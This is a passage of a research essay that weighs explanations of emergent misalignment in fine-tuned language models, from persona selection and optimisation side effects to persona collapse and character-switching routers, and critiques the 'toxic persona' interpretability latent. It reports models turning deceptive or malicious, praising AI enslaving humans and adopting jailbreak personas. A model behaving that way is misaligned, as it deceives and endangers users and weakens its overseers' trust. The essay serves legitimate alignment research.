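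Naming several characters may be an honest way to state uncertainty, but it earns less credit than naming one character and being right. If a defender names three, each implying a different change, and gives each a probability of 0.3, the account can gain at most 3 to 1.

The author said in the comments that they would not have treated an absence of emergent misalignment as strong evidence against the account. The same calculation shows how this position can be coherent and not just a way to avoid being proved wrong. Suppose emergent misalignment had a probability of 30% under the account and 3% under its rivals. Observing it would then favour the account by 10 to 1, while its absence would have favoured the rivals by only about 1.4 to 1. These numbers are invented, however, and the author would have needed to state real ones before the experiment.

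### What the account can still rule out

A defender can reply that critics are judging a framework as if it were a single hypothesis. Evolutionary theory faces the same complaint, because an inventive biologist can think of an advantage for almost any trait, but biologists judge it partly by the specific hypotheses it produces. In some wasps, for example, brothers compete with each other to mate with their sisters. The theory implies that a mother laying eggs alone should produce mostly daughters, and that the excess of daughters should shrink when several mothers lay in the same place. Counting the offspring could have shown this prediction to be wrong.

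The persona-selection account also yields hypotheses of this kind. Marks and colleagues consider a developer who trains a warm, personable assistant to deny having emotions. We would probably suspect such a person of hiding their feelings, so Marks and colleagues predict that the model will infer something similar about the Assistant and make it less honest. They are vaguer about how far the effect would spread. If developers train the Assistant to be eager with aggressive users, they expect it to become more deceptive, though they hope this will extend only to white lies. They say the effect of training a fixed, scripted answer about emotions is unclear.

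So the framework can produce testable claims, but the comparison with evolution also sets a standard that it hasn't yet met. Biologists can say a good deal about what natural selection would not produce. Marks and colleagues list as an open question: "Which types of learning during post-training does PSM rule out?" (PSM is their abbreviation for the persona selection model.)

Another reply is that human writing limits which characters are available. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account as roughly true and argues that a persona made evil in one respect tends to become evil in others because the space of possible personas is constrained. The pretraining text may contain every kind of character, but some are more common than others. Spiteful people who also give dangerous advice presumably appear more often than spiteful people who are otherwise kind.

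If so, the weights are facts about the text and the model, so a defender can't choose them freely. Researchers could set some of them. One commenter imagined training a model on documents about two assistants who both like going to the beach: John, who also likes football and Renaissance art, and Sam, who also likes basketball and Dutch Golden Age art. After further training to like the beach, the model should pick up the other tastes of one or both. An experimenter could vary the number of documents about each assistant to find out how many more there must be about John before the model reliably likes football.

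The same essay limits what personas should have to explain. It describes a simple form of reasoning in which a model writes an answer, writes "wait", tries again a few times and picks the best attempt. This procedure doesn't depend on character, though character can affect which answers the model produces and which one it picks. The author also argues that the persona account will be a poor guide to superintelligent AI, because the pretraining text contains no real examples of such AI. Accepting these limits reduces both the number of results a defender has to explain and the explanations available for them.

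The most effective reply is an example showing that the persona account does not fit every possible result equally well. In another experiment by Betley's team, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. The author asked how anyone could have presented the opposite result as support for the account. The critic's best attempt was an obscure modern subculture that uses old names for fun, which the critic admitted was a stretch without a real example.

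But the result provides little evidence about character. Kind and cruel people in the 1880s would have given the same number of states, so the model may have inferred only the date of the text it was imitating.

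## Rival accounts that need no character

A model can learn something broad from a text, such as its date, without learning anything about its author's character. Researchers have proposed several ways that broad misalignment might also arise without the model inferring what sort of person wrote the training data. Some compete with the persona-selection account, while others could be true alongside it.

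### The general behaviour may be easier to learn

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice. The model could learn to give harmful advice in general or only on medical questions. Every training question is medical, so both behaviours fit the data. Which one the model learns depends on which is easier for training to reach, and the narrow behaviour includes an extra condition.

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) argues that general misalignment is easier than narrow misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability and found the general one much easier to achieve.

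Such a comparison needs a model that has learned only the narrow behaviour. A researcher can push training towards one by adding a penalty for changes elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model predicts the bad medical advice well. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions ($\pi$) move away from the original model's ($\pi_0$). A solution is efficient if it achieves a low loss with a small change to the parameters, and stable if the loss stays low when the parameters shift slightly. Ordinary training moves the parameters in small, noisy steps from their starting values, so it should tend to find solutions with both properties.

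Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing how the learning rate (the size of each training step) rose and fell would make the effects of fine-tuning narrower. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better answers to unrelated questions than the other. The largest gap in answer quality shrank as they sampled more answers, which suggests that much of it was noise. The test covered only one model and one dataset, but the result fits the idea that training doesn't easily reach the narrow solution.

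A model can learn both general misalignment and misalignment specific to its training domain. Earlier work by Soligo's group used LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. According to MATS, a research and educational programme, six of the adapters contributed to general misalignment and two specialised in misalignment within the training domain.

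The view that general harmfulness is easy to learn is compatible with persona selection, and each may be incomplete without the other. One plausible reason it is easy to learn is that the model already represents it, because the pretraining text contains many people who are harmful in several ways at once. The view also helps with a problem for strict conditioning, which implies that after enough examples the model should play a character who writes insecure code but is otherwise kind. If that character is hard to learn, training may end while the model is still playing a malicious one.

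The two accounts disagree over what can change the breadth of the effect. If only the evidence about the speaker matters, the same examples should produce the same breadth however researchers optimise the model, whereas if ease of learning matters, changing the optimisation alone could change the breadth. The penalty doesn't settle this, because it holds the Assistant to good behaviour on everything except medicine, and a defender of personas can say that this is also evidence about the speaker.

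### Side effects of optimisation

A model uses the same parameters for many purposes, so an update that improves one behaviour can disturb others. Emergent misalignment might be broad because of this sharing.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, develop the mathematics for a related puzzle, which is that fine-tuning on harmless material such as maths tutoring can weaken a model's safety training. They measure the damage to a safety behaviour by how far the model's answers drift from those of the original model. For a small change in the parameters, $\Delta\theta$, the damage is approximately

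$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

where the matrix $F$ records how sharply the answers respond to movement in each direction. Only a few directions matter much. If a model had 7 billion parameters and 1,000 sensitive directions, an update in a random direction would have only about one seven-millionth of its squared length in the sensitive ones. Training on an unrelated task should therefore be safe.

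Springer and colleagues argue that it isn't, because the updates do not keep pointing the same way. The loss surface is curved, so a path that starts out avoiding the sensitive directions can bend towards them. If $\gamma$ is the strength of this bending and $t$ is training time, the drift into the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to $\gamma t^2$. The damage depends on the square of the drift and on the curvature $\lambda$ in those directions, so early in training it grows at least in proportion to

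$$\lambda\,(\gamma t^2)^2 = \lambda\gamma^2 t^4$$

Under this scaling, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. The proof assumes that the bending exists, and its main version starts from a model whose safety behaviour is exactly as intended.

The theory also implies that developers can't protect a model just by blocking the updates that initially look dangerous. Blocking failed in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), where stopping weight updates along a set of persona directions left broad misalignment at 26.6%, against 26.7% without the block. This result does not show that curvature was the reason.

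#### Why the damage looks malicious

Springer and colleagues explain how far a safety behaviour may shift, but not what replaces it. A model that had lost the ability to refuse would presumably help with more harmful requests, but it is less clear why it would suggest, unprompted, that artificial intelligence should enslave humans.

Forgetting during fine-tuning may bring back habits from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues compared each of seven misaligned models with its corresponding pretrained model on 320 questions designed to test for harmful answers. The average scores differed significantly in all seven comparisons, and scores on individual questions correlated at only about 0.3 on average. So the pretrained model's habits may contribute to the misalignment, but fine-tuning did not simply restore them.

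Another possibility is that harmful features lie close to whatever the training strengthens. Neural networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that partly overlap, which researchers call superposition. If training moves the activations by an amount $\eta$ along one feature's direction $f_1$, then the reading along another direction $f_2$ changes by

$$\eta\,(f_1 \cdot f_2)$$

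Suppose $f_1$ stands for insecure code, $f_2$ for hurting people, and the overlap between them is 0.3. Ten units of training on the first would then add three units of the second, even though no training example mentioned hurting anyone. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to emergent misalignment. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Minegishi's team measured the similarity between the training data and a harmful direction, and found that a shared geometry pushes the model's answers towards harm.

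Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar overlap in the prompts alone. Fine-tuning moved the activations for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions in similar directions. When they measured activations at the last token of each prompt, the movements were more alike where the prompts had overlapped more beforehand. They could also use a question's activations before fine-tuning to predict its alignment score afterwards, and this accounted for 20–50% of the variation between questions. (Li and colleagues, also in 2026, make a related argument from the similarity of answers to the training data.)

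This approach predicts successfully without referring to a character, but it does not rule characters out. The predictor needs scores from some fine-tuned answers before it can forecast the rest, and the activations it uses could reflect which questions give a malicious speaker the best opportunity to be harmful.

Zhang and colleagues also report a result that the persona-selection account does not easily explain. They built two datasets from chemistry questions on StackOverflow, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and the other with the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. A person who writes popular chemistry answers is probably knowledgeable and helpful, so few people applying the persona rule in advance would have expected the upvoted set to do harm. A by-product account predicts some damage from almost any training, but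 it also has to explain why the downvoted answers were worse, and the obvious reason is their poor content. A defender of personas could attribute the harm from the upvoted answers to the brusque manner of many forum experts, but only after the fact.

Other evidence suggests that different harmful datasets affect the same parts of a model. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different harmful tasks changes the weights in similar ways. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identifies a small set of parameters that contributes to emergent misalignment and finds that these parameters overlap substantially across training domains. A general mechanism for producing harmful text would explain both findings, but so would a single malicious character that several datasets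 elicit.

#### Where by-products and personas disagree

By-product accounts are compatible with the persona-selection account's claim that fine-tuning mostly reuses what pretraining built. They can also use the surprise-based explanation of the educational control, in which training on a reply produces a smaller update when the request already makes that reply likely.

How far the superposition and persona accounts disagree depends on why features overlap. If the features for insecure code and malice overlap because the same people tend to produce both in the pretraining text, the superposition account is close to a mathematical restatement of the persona account. If some overlaps are accidents of how the network packed its features together, fine-tuning should also strengthen overlapping features that have nothing to do with the speaker. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code might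 start mentioning an unrelated topic whose feature happened to overlap with the one for insecure code. Researchers could predict the topic by measuring the overlaps before fine-tuning, whereas the persona account would give no reason to expect it.

### Damage to the ability to play characters

Fine-tuning might also damage a model's ability to portray characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that in emergent misalignment the model becomes worse at telling characters apart and at keeping each one consistent, whatever happens to the Assistant's own values.

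They tested the idea by asking models to play 100 ordinary characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and to answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. This has 30 scored questions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with answers from 0 to 5. Each model answered each question ten times as each character. Let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average answer of persona $p$ to question $q$, and let $\sigma_{pq}$ be the standard deviation of its repeated answers. Costa and Vicente use two measures:

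$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q} \operatorname{sd}_p(\mu_{pq}), \qquad R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}$$

Moral susceptibility, $S$, is the standard deviation of the personas' average answers to each question, averaged over the set of questions $Q$. It is high when different personas answer differently. Moral robustness, $R$, is one divided by $\bar{\sigma}$, the average of $\sigma_{pq}$ over all personas and questions. It is high when the same persona keeps giving the same answer to a question.

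Costa and Vicente fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models on the insecure code from Betley's team, and other copies on secure code. After insecure code, susceptibility rose by an average of 70%, and it was higher than after secure code in every family. The other main results compare as follows:

| Measure | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in robustness, four families | −75% | −60% |
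| GPT-4o answers at either end of the scale (19% before training) | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-4o susceptibility on a personality questionnaire | +88% | +1% |
| GPT-4o robustness on the same personality questionnaire | −77% | −57% |

Much of the instability therefore comes with fine-tuning of any kind. The percentages understate the remaining difference because robustness is the reciprocal of variation. A model that loses 60% of its robustness varies 2.5 times as much as before, while one that loses 75% varies four times as much. The size of the gaps also differed. When repeated answers disagreed, they were mostly within one point of each other after fine-tuning on secure code, but often two or more points apart after fine-tuning on insecure code.

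Training on insecure code had not simply made the models incompetent. None of the four families showed a statistically detectable loss on a broad knowledge test afterward. GPT-4o also gave 300 correct answers out of 300 on a task that required it to look up a number in a table and reply in the questionnaire's format.

Other harmful datasets raised susceptibility much less. In two Qwen models, fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice raised it by 4–16%, and several of these increases were small relative to their standard errors. Robustness fell by 38–47% after the bad advice, compared with 26% after good medical advice.

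#### How well collapse explains the results

The rise in susceptibility is an odd sign of collapse. If a model could no longer tell its characters apart, we would expect their answers to become more alike, but their average answers moved further apart. Costa and Vicente attribute this to the characters' answers becoming more extreme, which can increase the distance between them. Their earlier abstract described susceptibility as the ability to differentiate characters, and took its rise as a sign of "dysregulated differentiation". If susceptibility had fallen, they could have said that the model had lost that ability. Their account therefore has some of the flexibility that critics complain of in persona explanations, and the loss of robustness is better evidence for it than the rise in susceptibility.

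The choice of models also affected the averages. The earlier abstract included DeepSeek-V3.1 and reported a 55% rise in susceptibility and a 65% fall in robustness. The later version leaves DeepSeek out of the main analysis and adds a second large Qwen model. Costa and Vicente say they excluded DeepSeek because both fine-tuned copies answered most open questions with code, and its robustness fell by about 35% after either dataset. That worry is reasonable, but it also applies, in a milder form, to Qwen3, which they kept. On a 100-point scale, the coherence of Qwen3's open answers fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after insecure code and to 45.6 after secure code.

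Costa and Vicente's comparison with toxic characters bears more directly on persona selection. They had the original models play eight such characters, including a vengeful prison guard and a corrupt gang enforcer, and these characters gave low scores to care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, kept care and fairness high, and most raised the other scores too. None of the toxic characters reproduced this pattern. But eight openly villainous characters are a small sample, and a subversive character who wanted to seem trustworthy might well claim to care about everything. A habit of agreeing with the questionnaire's statements would also produce high scores.

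The other result comes from inside Qwen3. Costa and Vicente recorded its activations for 1,000 persona prompts and estimated how many directions the variation between personas effectively occupied, using the participation ratio:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along one direction. The ratio is ten if the variation is spread equally over ten directions, and one if it all lies along a single direction. Moving every persona the same distance towards malice would leave the ratio unchanged. In the final layer, the ratio fell by 10.5% after fine-tuning on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point, and there was one training run for each dataset. This is evidence of a small change that a uniform shift can't explain.

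Costa and Vicente say that collapse and persona selection can happen together, which is probably right. A shift towards malicious characters explains why a model would praise the enslavement of humans, which less consistent characters do not explain by themselves. Collapse could explain why the malicious character appears so erratically. The two accounts conflict only if someone claims that fine-tuning changes the Assistant but leaves the model's other characters unchanged.

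Costa and Vicente suggest a way to test persona selection separately from collapse. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers for a range of characters. If the Assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed distinct and consistent, persona selection could occur without collapse.

### Switching between characters

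The last kind of explanation still includes characters but attributes part of the behaviour to something else. In one version, which Marks and colleagues call the router view, a mechanism learned in post-training selects which character to play, as with the model that switches characters to keep users engaged.

In the Alice and Bob example, switching to Bob whenever the 2024 Olympics come up misleads the user, even though neither character lies.

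Marks and colleagues think such a mechanism would probably be much simpler than the characters it controls, perhaps no more than pattern matching, and might not work well in situations unlike those in training. Its effective goal should therefore be easy to guess from the training data. Each reply would still sound like some character, so a researcher could detect the switch only by comparing replies.

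The post does not directly demonstrate a router, but it gives evidence that characters are not the whole system. It cites earlier studies that found a few features specific to post-trained models, fewer than 1% of the total in one case. These features often relate to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions or chat formatting. Models also sometimes drop the Assistant. Some models asked to repeat a word many times eventually produce text that resembles pretraining data. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the placeholder "{prompt}", it continued what seemed to be a computer program. These cases show that a model's output does not always come from the Assistant, but they do not show that anything else in the model has a goal.

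A switch triggered by the mention of fish would be a natural explanation for the results Dubiński and colleagues got with poisonous recipes. Persona selection would still be useful, because the switch doesn't explain what the second character is like. The router view conflicts only with the stronger claim that the Assistant's traits explain everything the system does.

A behavioural test could also distinguish Alice from Bob. A researcher could ask about the 2024 Olympics and an unrelated event from 2023 in the same message. Alice, if she were lying about the Olympics, would have no reason to hide what she knew about the other event, but Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, would know about neither. The model might switch back from Bob halfway through its reply, so anyone predicting a switch to Bob would have to say beforehand how long it should last.

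## Do the labels on sparse features show that they are personas?

Researchers have looked inside models because behavioural tests can't easily distinguish a model that plays a malicious character from one that has only become more harmful. The best-known result is OpenAI's "misaligned persona" latent. Researchers chose that name, which seems to favour the persona-selection account, after reading a small sample of text. Its value as evidence depends on how they found the latent and how accurate such labels prove to be when tested.

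### Finding the latent

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe OpenAI's method in full and call the latent the "toxic persona". Their autoencoder covers the middle layer of the base model and has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on any one token. They fine-tuned copies of the chat model on insecure code or on obviously bad advice in eight fields, such as health and car maintenance, and compared them with the original:

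1. They ran the original and each fine-tuned model on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and measured how much each latent's average activation had risen.
2. They ranked the latents by their average rise across the nine fine-tuned models and kept the top 1,000. The toxic persona latent came tenth, so they call it #10.
3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned behaviour.
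4. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, used the highest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and selected the ten latents with the strongest effects.
5. They read the passages of web text and chat logs on which each of the ten was most active, with help from OpenAI's o3 model, and wrote labels.

The researchers therefore knew that a latent could make GPT-4o misbehave before they decided what it represented.

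They print three of the web passages that led them to read latent #10 as the speech of morally questionable characters. In one, wartime airmen joke about firing on mansions. Another is a mock-admiring history of Texas that credits the state with reintroducing slavery by using prisoners of war. The third is a news report about an award for sexist remarks. Only the airmen are clearly morally questionable characters speaking for themselves, since the history is satire and the news report quotes offensive remarks to criticise them. In chat logs, the latent responded to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and to text that users had described as offensive.

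Six of the other nine labels involve sarcasm or something close to it, such as understatement. Two more hardly suggest bad behaviour. The researchers describe #401 as a "mixed-genre textual corpus" and #573 as reflective first-person prose and dialogue. Yet both are among the ten latents that most strongly steer GPT-4o towards misalignment, so a latent's label can be a poor guide to its effects.

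### Three claims about one latent

Calling #10 a persona learned in pretraining combines three claims, which need different evidence. The best supported is that the latent changes behaviour. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. (Researchers have also found directions with similar effects without using autoencoders.)

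Wang and colleagues also tested why fine-tuning might make latent #10 more active. Steering the original model with #10 made every bad-advice dataset easier for it to predict and almost every good-advice dataset harder. Making the latent more active would therefore reduce the model's loss during training on bad advice. But steering with #10 increased illegal recommendations and not factual errors, which is odd if the latent represents the sort of person who gives wrong advice. Steering with a different latent, labelled "sarcasm/satire", did increase factual errors.

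The claim that #10 represents a character is harder to support. Wang's team argues that it stands for a simulated character with consistent traits rather than directly for one trait. The most specific evidence is that #10 responds more to jailbreaks that ask the model to play an amoral character than to jailbreaks that use other tricks, such as presenting a harmful request as historical research. #10 peaks higher on a randomly chosen jailbreak of the first kind than on one of the second kind 93% of the time, and higher than on a randomly chosen harmless instruction 96% of the time.

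However, the comparison lacks prompts that describe harmless characters in similar detail. A judge model sorted the jailbreaks by whether they described an "atypical and transgressive" persona, and the ones that did may also have contained more toxic language. If so, a latent for toxic language would produce the same result.

Steering with #10 makes GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, but this may not answer the objection. Several works warn against inferring what a latent represents from the effects of steering with it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that a latent chosen for its activity on reasoning may respond only to a word such as "wait", which is common in reasoning. Steering with that latent can still change how the model reasons, because the model has learned what usually follows the word. Something similar could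 be true of #10, whose direction is most aligned with output words such as "killing", "attackers" and "executions". If steering pushes a model towards violent words, the rest of the network may produce a villainous character to fit them.

Wang's team also trained versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by rewarding incorrect answers. Some of these models mentioned playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning. This is evidence that personas matter in o3-mini, but it does not show what #10 represents in GPT-4o.

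The remaining claim is that the model learned the latent in pretraining. The autoencoder learned its directions from the base model alone, and latent #10 was already active in that model on ordinary text, so the direction existed before post-training. But this would be true of any working latent in the same autoencoder. The method could not have found a direction that first appeared in post-training, so we can't use it to measure how much of emergent misalignment comes from directions that existed before then.

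### How labels go wrong

A label can be based on a tiny sample of the passages that activate a latent. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, used the ten highest-activating sentences. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that latents that reliably reappear across training runs are active on about 0.44% of tokens in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. At that rate, a latent would be active on 44,000 of every ten million tokens. If it responded strongly to villains and weakly to all quoted speech, its top ten passages might all involve villains, and the label would leave out most of what the latent does.

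Several labels can also fit the same passages. The airmen's conversation could be labeled as quoted speech, boasting, violence or war. A researcher who already knows that the latent causes misalignment will probably notice the violence first.

A latent may not activate even on text written to match its label. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, labels one latent as responding to instructions for web development. *SAEExplainer* (2026) generated texts from that label, and the latent did not activate on any of them. It responded to material about the Dart programming language, a much narrower subject.

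#### Scoring a label

Researchers can check labels automatically with a method called detection, in which a judge model reads a label and a mixture of passages and predicts which passages activate the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each latent in a small model, Pythia 160M. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, where guessing would give about 0.5. Only a quarter of the labels scored above 0.8.

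A high score does not guarantee the right label. Suppose a latent responds only to villains' speech, but its label is "hostile tone". Suppose also that 80% of the villains' passages are hostile, compared with 5% of the inactive ones. The judge would then be correct on

$$\frac{80\% + 95\%}{2} = 87.5\%$$

of the passages. These percentages are invented, but they show how a wrong label could beat the average score in Paulo and Belrose's experiment. Random inactive passages are too easy to reject, because most web text is neither villainous nor hostile.

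*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a better procedure. The language model that writes each label is given up to ten of the latent's top passages and five from each quarter of its activation range, so the examples include weak responses. A different model tests the label. The test includes harder negative examples, in which the latent is inactive but another with a similar direction is active.

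#### Retraining the autoencoder

An autoencoder starts from random values, and different starting values can produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order and counted a latent as shared if both its input and output directions closely matched those of a latent in the other run. In Pythia 160M, 42% of latents were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, only 30% of the 131,000 latents in each autoencoder were shared.

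A latent could have a convincing label even when the second run had no match for it. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. So a good label doesn't show that a latent is one of the natural units of the model's computation.

Other results are more encouraging. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a typical latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They used a looser definition of a match and smaller autoencoders, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's. Most latents reappeared in almost all of the other runs or in almost none. The reliable ones contributed most of what was needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word, while the unreliable ones mostly responded to details such as word fragments or punctuation. Even the unreliable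 latents lay within a region of activation space that was similar across runs, though each run seemed to pick out different directions within it.

A latent with effects as broad as those of #10 seems more likely to be one of the reliable ones. But Wang's team used a single autoencoder, with far more latents than any of these. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs fell as autoencoders grew and rose with longer training. Wang's autoencoder was both larger and trained on more text than theirs, so we can't tell from either study whether #10 would reappear, though someone could retrain the autoencoder to find out.

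#### Labels for random networks

In a stricter test, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned parameters of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models, even though the random models had learned nothing about language.

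In their scoring method, a judge had to pick out the tokens on which a latent was active. Random models can do well at this because they still give the same word a consistent pattern of activations, and most of their latents responded to only one or a few different tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to more varied text. The toxic persona latent seems to be one of these more abstract latents, since the words on which it is most active are often not the offensive ones. It is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of consistent activations on the same words, but a high label score alone could not have ruled that out.

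In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. Labels for these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test, they generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked how many an autoencoder could recover. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9%. The fourth, the type OpenAI used, recovered 43%. All four mainly recovered the most common features, and a feature for a malicious character may not be among the most common in a chat model.

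### A fair check of one label

A researcher could test the toxic persona label by writing texts for which competing labels predict different activations. The labels "villain's speech", "quoted speech", "hostile tone" and "satire" all fit the published passages at least partly. Each text in the table below fits only one of these labels, so it should strongly activate the latent only if that label is correct.

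| Control text | Villain's speech | Quoted speech | Hostile tone | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poisoner calmly explains his plan in a first-person story, without quotation marks | High | Low | Low | Low |
| A newspaper quotes a nurse thanking volunteers | Low | High | Low | Low |
| A parent writes a furious letter about a dangerous road crossing | Low | Low | High | Low |
| A good-natured columnist offers a mock guide to missing trains | Low | Low | Low | High |

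One text of each kind would not be enough, because the latent might respond to a text's subject, such as poison or trains. The researcher might write 50 of each, varying the subject and keeping the lengths similar. People who have not seen any activations would confirm that each text fits its intended label and no other. The researcher would then run the texts through the model and show the activations to a second group of raters, who would choose the best label or say that none fits. These raters should not know that the latent causes misalignment or which label its discoverers preferred.

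If only the poisoner texts activated the latent strongly, that would support the label "villain's speech". If the angry-parent texts activated it just as strongly, "menace" or "hostility" would describe it better than the persona label.

Even a successful result would not show whether the latent tracks the speaker or the subject, because the poisoner is talking about poison. A persona should persist across everything one speaker writes, so a further set of texts could have the same poisoner discuss his roses and an innocent gardener give the same advice in the same words. The latent would be tracking the speaker if it stayed more active for the poisoner than for the gardener, and the subject if it became active only when the poisoner mentioned murder.

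### Four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to repeat OpenAI's work. They fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They also fine-tuned other copies on good advice in the same fields, so that comparing the two would cancel out changes caused by the subject alone.

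They then read the labels of the 200 latents that had risen most in each field, taking them from Neuronpedia where possible. They picked out latents whose labels suggested jailbreaks, toxic content, manipulation or sarcasm, and some that had fallen whose labels suggested safety or empathy. Finally, they used the selected latents to steer the models trained on good advice.

| Model | Latents selected | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment from steering | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning |
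|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

(The last column gives the highest figure for any of the three fields. The paper's own summary gives lower figures for Llama and Qwen.)

Vetter and colleagues chose latents by their labels before steering with them, so their choice was a forecast. About 20% of the selected latents caused misalignment, while 50 random latents per model from the same group of 200 almost never did. In Gemma 2, for example, the average latent's best result was 4.63% for the selected latents and 0.06% for the random ones. The labels therefore help predict what a latent will do.

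This supports the labels as descriptions of harmful content more than of characters, because the researchers selected for both. The successful latents in Gemma 3 include "Lethal Force Advocacy" and "Infidelity Advice Detector", which name subjects. Another, "Taboo Content Framing", is active on common function words, and its name comes from the words it makes more likely in the output, such as "immoral" and "slavery".

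The latent that produced 62% misalignment is labeled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", and steering with it made Gemma 3 speak as a self-proclaimed harmful assistant. But the latent activates when users ask the model to become evil, so it could represent either the evil character or the request for one. Subtracting it reduced misalignment from 35% to 5.4% in the model trained on bad medical advice, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% in the one trained on bad legal advice.

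#### Where the latents come from

Vetter's team next searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 of the latents that caused misalignment. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation, including fan pages about fictional characters and first-person accounts of abuse. If the model had learned a malicious persona from such documents, one might expect fine-tuning on them to bring it out.

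It did not. For three of the latents, the researchers selected 1,000 documents, wrote a matching user prompt for each and had a language model tidy the text while keeping its content and tone. Of the models trained on these pairs, the most misaligned gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time, and 32% of its answers were incoherent. Training on the raw documents worked even less well and often made the models write like web pages.

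The researchers then had a language model write new pairs of instructions and replies, using the same documents only as inspiration. Gemma 3 trained on these pairs gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent answers 9.6% of the time. Gemma 2 trained on the pairs based on Gemma 3's latent also gave misaligned answers, 10.8% of the time.

Some of this comes from the way the language model writes such pairs. When the researchers used random web documents as inspiration instead of the selected ones, at the same learning rate, Gemma 3 still reached 4.0%, compared with 10.4%, and Gemma 2 reached 3.8%, compared with 6.3%. The villainous content therefore accounts for more than half of the effect in Gemma 3 but less than half in Gemma 2.

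A defender of personas can explain well why the human-written documents failed. Fans write fan pages about villains, and victims usually write accounts of abuse, so neither kind of document suggests that the Assistant is malicious. In the synthetic pairs, by contrast, the Assistant itself replies to a user. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the Assistant's role.

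But this explanation weakens the case for calling the latents personas. If pages written by ordinary fans strongly activate the latents, then the latents respond to villainy as a subject, not only to villains as speakers. Vetter's team also found that training on the raw documents increased the activity of 21 of the 23 latents, so a "persona" latent can become more active without the Assistant becoming malicious.

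The difference might also have nothing to do with character, since the human-written text may have failed because its wording was unfamiliar to the models. Wang's team found that real vulnerable code and poor human answers to maths questions caused almost no misalignment after excluding incoherent models, and that feature #10 activated fairly weakly. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote some of the human datasets, the models trained on them became more coherent. To separate the effects of format and phrasing, researchers would need human-written instructions and replies with the same villainous content, which Vetter's team leaves for future work.

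### Which representations get a label

Marks and colleagues also point out that evidence from inside models may make fine-tuning seem to mostly reuse representations from pretraining because those are the easiest for researchers to interpret.

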